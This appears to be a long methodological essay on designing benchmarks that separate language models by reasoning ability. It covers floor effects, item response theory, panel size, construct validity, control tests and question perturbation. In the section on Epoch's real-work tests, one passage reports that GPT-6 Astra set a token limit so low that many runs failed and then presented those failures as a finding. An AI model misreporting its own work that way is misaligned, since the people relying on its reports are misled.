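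Ranks don't measure the size of a gap, which can matter a great deal. On the disguised PlanBench problems, the two reasoning models each solved at least 115, while none of the nine standard models solved more than 5. Based on ranks alone, this result has a 3.6% probability of occurring by chance, but the size of the gap makes the evidence much stronger than that. However, both reasoning models came from OpenAI, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated models would.

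It also helps to have one number for the whole panel. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use an index based on the Gini mean difference, which is the average gap between the scores of two models. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write, check or repair logical proofs, and a program does the marking. They ran 24 models and give three of them as an example:

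| Model | MATH-500 | A ProofGrid proof-writing task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 94% |
| Average gap between two models | 2.6 points | 39.3 points |

To show that a test separates stronger models from weaker ones, the researcher has to check that the top-scoring models are the ones other evidence suggests are better reasoners. A wide spread of scores is not enough on its own, since a test of obscure notation could spread models out just as widely.

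### Floor effects

All of these calculations fail when every model scores near zero. Testers can fix this by adding stronger models or easier questions, and results from Slay the Spire, a strategy card game with built-in difficulty settings, show why it is worth having both. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the base setting to winning more than 90% of runs. On the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while the other models tested won almost none.

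The base setting would have shown a floor effect half a year earlier and is now too easy to separate the best models. The hardest setting separates two models from the rest but can't rank the others. A researcher who tested only the hardest setting, without those two models, might have reported a shared failure, although top human players win an estimated 85% of such runs. (The 3-point gap between Sol and Astra is too small to rank them. Detecting a true gap of that size four times out of five would take about 2,600 runs for each model.)

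Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish two kinds of saturation at high scores. In ceiling saturation, the best two or three models score around 95%. In discriminative saturation, most models score above 90%, and the test stops separating levels of ability only at this stage. Similarly, a test that most models fail completely can still separate them from the few that pass, as the disguised PlanBench problems did once the panel included o1-preview. ProofGrid also contains tasks that no model solves, and nobody can know yet whether they will separate future models.

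On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. Models that score 24% and 27% on such a test are at the floor, even though both scores are well above zero.

### One question and the total score

A test can separate models well even if many of its questions contribute nothing. To find the useful ones, researchers often correlate the results on one question with the models' total scores on all the others. They leave the question itself out of the total because it would otherwise correlate partly with itself. For a question marked right or wrong, the correlation is:

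r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average total of the models that passed the question, M₀ is the average total of those that failed it, s is the standard deviation of all the totals, and p is the share of models that passed. Suppose 4 of 16 models pass a question. Those four average 60 points on the rest of the test, the other twelve average 30, and the standard deviation is 18. Then r is (60 − 30)/18 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.72, so models that passed this question tended to do well on the rest of the test. A negative r means that weaker models passed more often, which Truong and colleagues used as a warning sign to find faulty questions.

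If no model passes, M₁ and the correlation are undefined. If only one model passes, the value depends entirely on that model's total. A panel with a narrow range of ability also lowers the correlation because of the range restriction described earlier.

Even with a good spread of results, a small panel of models gives very rough correlations. With 16 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.80. If none of the questions on a 500-question test were related to ability, about 12 would still reach 0.50 by chance. A researcher who keeps the questions with the highest correlations will therefore keep some whose correlations were high only by chance, and should check the selection on models that were not used to make it.

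*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) tests how well such statistics find faulty questions when data are scarce. Its stress test uses samples of 50 respondents and 200 questions. Even this is about three times as many respondents as a 16-model panel provides. The respondents can be models, prompts or runs. Adding prompts and runs is an easy way to reach 50, but 50 runs of three models provide evidence about only those three models.

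### The two-parameter model

Item response theory replaces the total score with an estimate of ability and gives each question a curve. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes a question is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the average is usually set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The separation a determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. If a is zero, all models have the same chance of passing. The formula also assumes that results on different questions are independent once ability is accounted for. Ali found that using one random seed for a whole run can break that assumption.

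*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a question's Fisher information as the precision the question contributes at a given ability. In this model, the information is a²P(1 − P). The table shows a hard question with a = 1.5 and b = 3.

| Model's ability (θ) | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.024 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.34 |
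| 3 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.34 |

The question gives about 23 times as much information about a model with ability 3 as about a model with ability 0. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With 100 questions like this one, the standard error is about 0.13 for a model at 3 and 0.64 for a model at 0. An error of 0.64 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 is too large for ranking ordinary models.

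Guessing makes the difference far greater. The three-parameter version adds a lower limit c, the chance that a model with very low ability still passes:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, c is about 0.25. The same question then gives 0.34 units of information about a model of ability 3 but only 0.0008 about a model of ability 0, a ratio of more than 400. The gap is this large because the weaker model's rare real successes are hard to distinguish from its lucky guesses.

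The information formula describes how much a question reveals about a model, assuming that we already know a and b. A test designer has the opposite problem of using models to learn about a question. Compare the hard question above with one that has a = 0.5 and b = 9, a very hard question that barely separates models:

| Model's ability (θ) | a = 1.5, b = 3 | a = 0.5, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
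| 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 82% | 7.6% |

Models with abilities between −0.5 and 0.5 almost always fail both questions. Ten models at 0 would each fail either question about 90% of the time, so we can't tell from their results which question separates models well. Testing two or three models at 3 or above, with several attempts each, would probably be enough to tell.

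If every model in the panel were at 3, their pass rates would show that the first question is easier for them, but pass rates at a single level of ability can't show how steep the curve is. Estimating a requires models at several levels, including some near b.

### How many models the estimates need

Testing companies have far more data than benchmark makers do. According to *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026), traditional methods often require hundreds of responses to calibrate a question for a high-stakes test.

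A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a question's true separation, a, is 1.5, the models' abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we know each model's ability exactly. For a question of average difficulty (b = 0), each model contributes θ²P(1 − P) to the precision of a, which averages about 0.093. With n models, the estimate's margin of error is 1.96 / √(0.093n). The same method gives the margins for a hard question, after allowing for b also being unknown.

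| Models | Margin for a, average question (b = 0) | Margin for a, hard question (b = 3) | Chance that no model passes the hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±1.9 | ±4.1 | 71% |
| 30 | ±1.2 | ±2.6 | 42% |
| 100 | ±0.6 | ±1.4 | 5% |
| 300 | ±0.4 | ±0.8 | below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | ±0.2 | ±0.5 | close to 0 |

With 12 models, the separation of an average question whose true value is 1.5 could be estimated almost anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 3. Usually no model would pass the hard question, and its separation then couldn't be estimated without extra assumptions. These figures are optimistic, because in practice the models' abilities must also be estimated from the same data, and the approximation is crude for small panels.

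In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) took question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three item response models, and checked whether four estimation tools recovered the true values. Two of the tools, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, are classical methods from human testing. The other two, variational inference and a neural network, scale better to large benchmarks. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the scalable ones could give unreliable results about questions and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

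Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, summarises their results as showing that 30 test takers are too few to recover question parameters well. That fits the rough calculation above, where a separation of 1.5 estimated from 30 models has a margin of error of ±1.2.

The warning about distributions conflicts with good panel design. A panel with flagship models at the top, a weak anchor at the bottom and matched pairs in between is clustered on purpose. It works well for comparing groups, but the models' abilities won't follow a normal distribution. For a panel of 16 entries, I expect the group comparison to be useful and the estimates of how well single questions separate models to be close to worthless.

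*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 open models at random into two sets of 500 and estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions from each set. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. But the 1,000 models included only 50 combinations of base family and size, so both halves contained close relatives of the same models. The result shows that the difficulties are stable for that population, but different questions could still be hard for a new type of model. The result also concerns only difficulty, which is easier to estimate than how well a question separates stronger from weaker models.

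Bulut's own analysis shows that a simpler statistical model can work with less data. Bulut simulated leaderboards of 27 or 54 coding agents, each combining a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies the model's tools and prompts. The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues because Bulut's simulation gave every task the same separation, so only difficulty had to be estimated.

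Bulut also used real data from 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Twenty-seven tasks went unsolved in every run, so the two-parameter model could use only the other 473. This model fitted the data better than a simpler one that assumes every task separates models equally well, but the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. A researcher who only wants to rank models would therefore get nearly the same ranking from the simpler one. Neither the two-parameter model nor the correlation between task results and total scores can show whether stronger models would solve the 27 unsolved tasks.

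More complicated statistical models need even more data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a version that allowed for several abilities had up to about 25,000 parameters, estimated from the results of only 134 AI models. The paper bases its main findings on a simpler analysis, partly because it was more stable with so few AI models.

Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that any team can run on its own data:

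1. Fit the chosen model to the real results and save the estimated parameters.
2. Treat those estimates as the truth and generate artificial results for the same number of models, with the same spread and clusters of ability.
3. Fit the model again to the artificial results.
4. Repeat this at least 100 times and compare the new estimates with the ones that generated the data.

If the estimates of a vary greatly from one run to the next, the panel is too small to support claims about how well individual questions separate models. The researcher can still report average results for groups of similar questions. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the panel is large enough, because real data don't follow the chosen statistical model perfectly, as the artificial data do.

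### Twelve models and 41,871 questions

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks using only 12 models. Eight were strong for their time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four were chosen because they were weak, such as Gemma-2B and Vicuna-7B. All 12 were standard models.

A neural network estimated one ability for each model and four properties for each question: difficulty, separation, guessing rate, and feasibility (the highest chance of success a very able model can reach). The network is pseudo-Siamese, like one of the four tools that Jiang and colleagues tested.

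The ability estimates look fairly reliable. When Zhou and colleagues split the test results into two parts and ranked the models on each, the rankings matched exactly. Tens of thousands of questions are plenty for ranking 12 models. The network also predicted with 80% accuracy whether a model would answer a question correctly, compared with about 72% for traditional methods.

The estimates for single questions are much less reliable. Each question has four unknown properties and at most 12 right-or-wrong results, some of which the researchers held back for testing. Twelve results can form only 4,096 patterns, so at least 90% of the 41,871 questions must share their full pattern with another question. If the network estimates different levels of separation for two questions with the same pattern, the difference must come from which results the researchers held back or from the fitting process.

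The two clusters of ability make this worse. If all eight strong models pass a question and all four weak models fail it, a curve with a = 3 fits the results well, but a = 10 fits better and a = 100 better still. The data put no upper limit on a, so the estimate depends on how the method restrains large values. Such a question may separate Vicuna-7B from DeepSeek-V3 very well but not separate two strong models from each other.

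Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of their question estimates by refitting the network on random subsets of the questions and comparing the results with the full fit. The correlations for separation were 0.82 with 30% of the questions, 0.78 with 50% and 0.74 with 70%. These figures are reasonable, although it is odd that they fall as the subset gets closer to the full set. But every refit used the same 12 models, so the test can't show whether 12 other models would have given similar estimates, which readers need to know before discarding a question.

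Their ranking of whole benchmarks also depends heavily on the measure. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, ranks last of the 11 benchmarks for average separation but first for average Fisher information. MATH and GSM8K rank first and second for separation but tenth and eleventh for information. Across all 11 benchmarks, the two rankings are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.82.

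This is possible because a steep curve gives a lot of information over a narrow range of ability and almost none elsewhere. A question with a = 4 and b = 0 gives only about 0.005 units of information about a model with ability 2, while a question with a = 1 and b = 2 gives 0.25. GSM8K may contain steep questions that have become too easy for most of the panel. For a diagnostic benchmark, information at the ability level of the models the claim is about is a better measure than average a, which may be high because of questions that separate only much weaker models.

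ARC-C and HellaSwag were probably too easy for strong models, since that conclusion rests on thousands of answers and is visible in the raw scores. Zhou and colleagues also report that smaller benchmarks chosen by their method gave rankings closer to human preferences, which suggests that the estimates for individual questions are somewhat informative. But I wouldn't use those estimates to decide whether a particular question separates stronger models from weaker ones well.

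### Scoring rules that hide separation

The scoring rule can make a test appear to show no separation between models, even when the panel is large and varied. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models in the November 2026 round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On a pass-or-fail rule, all six would get zero, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

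A strict rule can hide a large difference in quality when each task has many requirements. Suppose one model meets each requirement 82% of the time and another 65% of the time, and a task counts as passed only if the model meets all of them. If the requirements are independent, the pass rates are:

| Requirements per task | Better model passes | Weaker model passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
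| 5 | 37% | 12% | 25 points |
| 10 | 14% | 1.3% | 12 points |
| 20 | 1.9% | 0.02% | 1.9 points |

With 20 requirements per task, the better model has about an 81% chance of failing all 11 tasks, and the weaker model is almost certain to. The same arithmetic applies to a long puzzle in which one wrong move counts as a failure. Strict scoring narrows the gap between the models when each task has 20 requirements, but widens it when each has five.

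The October round, as Mantell and Stewart describe it, had 11 tasks in five areas, with one attempt each and no human help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric items on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden the gap between these two models and the open models in the panel, which Mantell and Stewart say struggled even on well-defined tasks.

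Eleven tasks are still a small sample. Suppose the gap between two models averages 17 points over 11 tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap is then about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval includes zero. Anyone reporting a graded gap should therefore publish the scores for each task.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong things. Hong and colleagues point out that a 65% score may come mostly from the easier rubric items. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the tested models. That report could still get a respectable score from a rubric with many points for presentation.

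One solution is to give partial credit only for steps that depend on the ability being tested. ProofGrid's checker overlooks minor slips in notation and records where the first substantive error occurs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that leading models often had a good strategy for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. A designer should choose such a rule before seeing any results, and publish the graded score, which shows how far apart the models are, along with the strict score, which shows whether any model can do the whole task.

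## Checking that the difference lies in reasoning

Stronger models may score higher on a reasoning benchmark without reasoning any better. They are usually larger, know more facts, follow instructions more carefully and have seen more questions like the ones on the test. Any of these differences could explain the gap in scores.

### Comparing the test with other tests

The usual check compares the new test with existing ones. Besides discriminant validity, the test needs convergent validity, meaning that its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example that a model above average on one mathematics benchmark, MATH, should also be above average on another, FrontierMath. But if MATH scores predict history trivia scores as well as they predict FrontierMath scores, they are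 not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, even if the models can clearly solve the problems.

Scores on nearly all benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, though a methods note on the page reverses these two figures. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, one cause is that models released years apart differ on almost any task. So a panel that covers many release dates, though good for measuring separation, makes discriminant validity harder to show.

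Partial correlation helps somewhat. It estimates how closely two tests agree among models with the same score on a third. Suppose a new test correlates at 0.85 with an established reasoning test and at 0.80 with a knowledge test, and those two correlate with each other at 0.75. With knowledge held constant, the new test's correlation with reasoning is:

(0.85 − 0.80 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.75²)) = 0.63

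With reasoning held constant, the new test's correlation with knowledge is 0.47. The test seems to depend on both, and somewhat more on reasoning. But with 16 models, the 95% intervals run from about 0.17 to 0.86 for reasoning and from −0.06 to 0.79 for knowledge, so the data could not show which matters more.

The correlations the designer expected also matter. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down how reasoning relates to memory, knowledge and other abilities before they build a test, starting from established theories of human abilities. These theories relate reasoning to working memory, so some correlation with a memory test would not count against the benchmark. Kearns thinks it is misguided to import a whole human theory, because people have no equivalent of scaling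 laws, the regular improvement of language models with size. Whether or not the predictions come from a human theory, a designer who writes them down first can't explain away an unexpected result afterwards.

### How much of the common rise is model size?

Kearns tested whether models' general tendency to score well mostly reflects their size. The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of open models' results. They covered 4,395 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), such as evaluating logical formulas, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

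The standard tool is a factor model, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus error:

score = weights × abilities + error

Fitting the factor model means finding the weights that best reproduce the correlations between tasks. The factor model is not given the sizes of the language models, so anything that raises all scores together, including size, will look like a hidden ability. If two tasks each correlate at 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

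In the ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor in 591 models and named it "Artificial General Ability".

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. Each ability now depends partly on size:

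ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

Scores also follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because they can't fall far below the guessing rate or rise above 100%. The dominant factor then disappears, and three factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first covers tasks such as counting objects, the second logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third tasks with several steps to keep track of, which mostly the largest models can do. Kearns concludes that the general factor was best explained as a stand-in for model size.

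The results support a weaker conclusion. With the S-shaped curve but no size term, the three factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor broke up almost entirely because of the curve. Size still accounts for 38% to 55% of the differences between models on the new factors. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the common rise came from something else, perhaps better training data. The new model also had a lower average error than a rival method when predicting held-out subtasks (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

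A benchmark designer should therefore check for the effect of model size, but distrust any count of language models' abilities, since the count can change with the assumed shape of a curve. Little can be learned about reasoning training from these data, because the leaderboard scored the answer letter to which each model gave the highest probability, so no model wrote out a chain of thought.

### One general scale and what it misses

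Epoch AI accepts the common rise and measures it with its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses the same S-shaped curve as the two-parameter item response model, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The researchers fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover under a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but enough models took more than one benchmark to link them all. Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

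General capability doesn't fully predict a model's score on each benchmark. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed scores across benchmarks and found one large component and a second of borderline significance. The second, which gives the piece its title, combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics. It seems to reflect one company's priorities more than a distinct mental ability. Outside researchers extended the index to four dimensions in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, but four of their ten runs settled on a different solution, which suggests that the data can't yet support that much detail.

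A designer can use the single scale to fit a new benchmark's curve to standard models, then check whether reasoning models score above that curve. If they do, reasoning training helps on this benchmark more than their general capability would predict. If they fall on the curve, the result is ambiguous, because reasoning training also raises general capability. Ho and colleagues report that every model that advanced the frontier of the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They also warn that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

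Analyzing individual questions gives a finer picture. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies an item response model with several abilities to the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten were about safety. Without using these labels, the method repeatedly found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named "general reasoning" and "safety".

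| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with "general reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.97 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 0.94 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.81 |
| IFEval | Following instructions exactly | 0.72 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 0.67 |

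A low score on BBQ, a bias test, may reflect poor comprehension rather than prejudice. One question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what to avoid relying on a stereotype.

The label "general reasoning" is more specific than these figures justify. An instruction-following test correlates with this dimension slightly more strongly than a mathematics test does, and the closest match is a test that demands a lot of knowledge. "General capability" would fit just as well. Ai2 cautions that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier. Because the mix included ten safety tests, the method was likely to separate safety from everything else before it separated reasoning from knowledge, which is a finer difference.

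### Rating what each question demands

All of these methods infer abilities from a population of models, so a different set of models could change the answer. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) by rating the questions. (This is Lexin Zhou's group, not the one behind *Lost in Benchmarks?*.) They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, five areas of knowledge, volume (roughly how much work a question takes) and atypicality (how unfamiliar it is). GPT-4o rated the questions with these rubrics, mostly from 0 to 5, and panels of people who rated a sample largely agreed with it.

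The next step is to plot a model's success rate against the level of each demand, which shows roughly where the model starts to fail. The ratings also predict results on benchmarks that are new to the prediction program. Given one question that a model got right and one it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to have been answered correctly 81% of the time. With only a single rating of overall difficulty, it did so 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

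Lexin Zhou and colleagues then rated a dozen benchmarks that people cite as evidence for or against reasoning in language models.

| Benchmark | Typical reasoning level | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | About 1 | Very little |
| GSM8K | Low | Very little |
| MATH-500 | 2 to 3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
| GPQA Diamond | About 3 | Expert scientific knowledge |
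| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 3 to 4 | Length and unfamiliarity |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad problems) | Mostly 4 | Knowledge of mathematics |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | Knowledge, length and unfamiliarity |

Much of the disagreement about whether models can reason comes from citing different tests. A 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored close to the maximum on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could cite the first score as evidence that the model can reason and the last as evidence that it can't. GPQA Diamond is the clearest example of a misleading label. It is the harder subset of GPQA, but its questions require more expert knowledge and slightly less reasoning than those in the full set, so a gain on it is weak evidence of better reasoning.

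They also rated the puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking*. Larger puzzles were rated higher mainly on volume, while their reasoning demand stayed around the middle levels. This fits the earlier evidence that models slipped while carrying out a correct plan.

Ratings can't show which demand caused a failure when several demands are high together. The USAMO problems, for example, rate highly on reasoning, knowledge, length and unfamiliarity. Zhou's group found only a few questions with a high reasoning demand and low levels of every other demand. A designer who can't write such questions can add a control test instead.

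### A worked control comparison

Suppose we test a hybrid model with reasoning mode off and on, and then give it a control test that requires the same knowledge but little reasoning. For example, if a question on the original test asks which of four rivers crosses the most countries that joined the European Union after 2000, the control questions ask which countries each river crosses and when each country joined.

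| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| Knowledge control | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

The gains differ by 30 points. Model size can't explain this, because both modes use the same weights. Better recall of facts explains about 5 points if it helps both tests equally.

The first explanation to rule out is a ceiling effect, since the control had only 30 points left to gain and the reasoning test had 80. Comparing odds is therefore fairer than comparing gains in points. On the reasoning test, the odds of a correct answer rose from 0.25 to 1.22, a factor of 4.9. The same factor would have raised the control from 70% to 92%, but it reached only 75%, so the 100% limit can't account for the difference.

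A lower ceiling on the control could explain its small gain. Suppose 23% of the control questions have wrong answer keys, so that no model can score above 77%. The same 4.9-fold improvement on the sound questions would then raise the control score only from 70% to about 75%, as observed, and the comparison would be no evidence about reasoning. The designer should therefore audit the control as carefully as the main test and confirm that some model or person can score well above 75%. Ideally, the control score would start near 50%, leaving room to move in both directions.

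Several other explanations could account for some of the 30 points:

| Explanation | Extra check |
|---|---|
| Chance | Use more questions and repeat the runs |
| Reasoning mode helps most with obscure facts, and the main test has more of them | Keep only questions whose facts the model knows in both modes |
| The main test needs longer working, even though each step is trivial | Add a second control that is just as long but needs no inference |
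| Reasoning mode follows the answer format better | Read a sample of failed replies from both modes |
| Reasoning training included similar puzzles | Write new questions or alter the old ones |

With 100 questions in each test and one run per mode, the 95% confidence interval for the 30-point difference is about 12 to 48 points. With 400 questions, it narrows to about 21 to 39. Both intervals exclude zero, but with 100 questions the designer couldn't tell whether reasoning accounts for most of the 35-point gain or only a third of it.

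### Altering the questions

Exposure to similar questions is the hardest rival explanation to exclude, because developers rarely publish their training data. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a result from the science benchmark SciEval, where GPT-4 scored 65% on the public physics questions and 26% on new ones generated by a program. The generated questions may also have been harder, so a better test changes a question without changing the reasoning it needs.

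*GSM-Symbolic*, published by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple in October 2024, is the best-known attempt to check whether differences in scores come from reasoning. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A model that had learned how to solve a question should do about as well on every version of it. In another test, they added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. One question about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

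Changing only the names and numbers lowered the strongest models' scores only slightly, and GPT-4o and both o1 models stayed above 90%. Adding the irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more, by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model, about 32 for GPT-4o, and about 17.5 for o1-preview.

Chance can explain much of the smaller effects. Each generated set had 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on such sets have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. A spread this wide between versions is therefore not evidence that a model is fragile. A drop of 3 or 4 points from the original questions is also within the margin of error, because a model with a true score of 95% can easily get 97% or 93% on the 100 originals by luck. New numbers can also make the arithmetic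 harder, which would lower scores even for a model that had memorised nothing.

None of this explains the losses from irrelevant remarks, which are far too large to be due to chance. But those questions also test the ability to decide which information matters. Students also learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, so some of them would presumably subtract the kiwis too. A human comparison group would show how much of the loss is specific to language models.

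Results on the variant with irrelevant remarks are mixed evidence on whether all language models share a weakness. Every model did worse on it, but o1-preview lost only about half as many points as GPT-4o. Newer models also lost less on the disguised planning problems. GSM8K is now too easy to be worth altering for the strongest models, so a designer would do better to apply the method to harder questions.

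In the control comparison, the designer could run altered versions of the reasoning test in both modes. If the scores are 18% and 48%, the gain is still 30 points, so exposure explains little of the original 35-point gain. If they are 18% and 28%, the gain falls to 10 points, so most of the original gain depended on the particular questions.

### Are the gains reasoning or learned patterns?

Even when a gain passes all these checks, people still disagree about what reasoning models have learned. Sceptics think the training teaches more patterns for the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain. Others think it teaches something general enough to be called reasoning.

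Fodor argues that because developers design models to do well on benchmarks, a rising score may show only that they have fitted the models to the test. One study he cites found that training models on a benchmark's own practice questions doubled their performance, and that training on some benchmarks made the models worse at others. He also objects that FrontierMath marks only the final number, so a model could reach it through "complex but superficial heuristics". On GPQA, the gap between human experts and non-experts was wider on the hardest questions, but language models did no worse on those than on the rest, which suggests to him that models answer them differently from people.

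The GPQA argument has a simpler explanation. The hardest questions stand out mainly for the expert knowledge they require, and a model that has read the specialist literature may not find them unusually hard. The argument about final answers was reasonable, and it can be tested by marking whole proofs. When expert judges marked proofs for the USAMO 2025 problems, only one of the models tested scored above 20%. But Kearns notes that the best models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad the same year, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks. A shortcut for guessing numbers probably could not produce valid proofs. Most of Fodor's experimental evidence also comes from models without reasoning training, so it can't show what that training adds.

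On the other side, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on descriptions of invented languages with rules that go against the patterns of real ones. The prompts contained no examples of correct output, so common word sequences from the training data would usually lead a model to the wrong answer. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. This is good evidence against the view that language models only recombine surface patterns, but weaker evidence about reasoning. The researchers say they are not trying to demonstrate reasoning, and one of the models that showed some effect was a base model with no reasoning training.

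Zimmerman and colleagues also point out that almost anything a model does counts as pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough. "Is it reasoning or patterns?" may therefore have no answer as it stands. The two camps do make different predictions about how far the gains will spread, and researchers can test those:

- **New kinds of problem:** if the gains come from narrow patterns, they should mostly vanish on problems whose structure was absent from training. If they come from general reasoning, a good share should remain.
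- **Altered questions:** narrow patterns predict that reasoning models lose about as much as their standard partners when the wording changes. General reasoning predicts a smaller loss.
- **Tasks without a checker:** developers can't easily train on judgement or interpretation by automatic marking, so large gains there would be hard to attribute to practice on similar tasks.
- **Steps as well as answers:** a model that reasons should reach correct answers mostly through valid steps, and a false step planted in its working should usually change the answer or be corrected.

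The existing evidence on altered questions supports the general account, at least in part, because scores fell less for o1-preview and the later planning models than for their predecessors. But these comparisons did not use matched pairs, and nobody outside the companies knows how many disguised or reworded problems the newer models were trained on.

A controlled training experiment would be much more convincing. Researchers could train two copies of the same base model by reinforcement learning, one on many families of problems, including planning, and the other on the same families without planning. If the second copy improved at planning nearly as much as the first, practice on planning problems could not be the reason. DeepSeek has published its training method and base models, so a well-funded outside group could run a small version of this experiment.

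## Establishing that a failure is shared by all models

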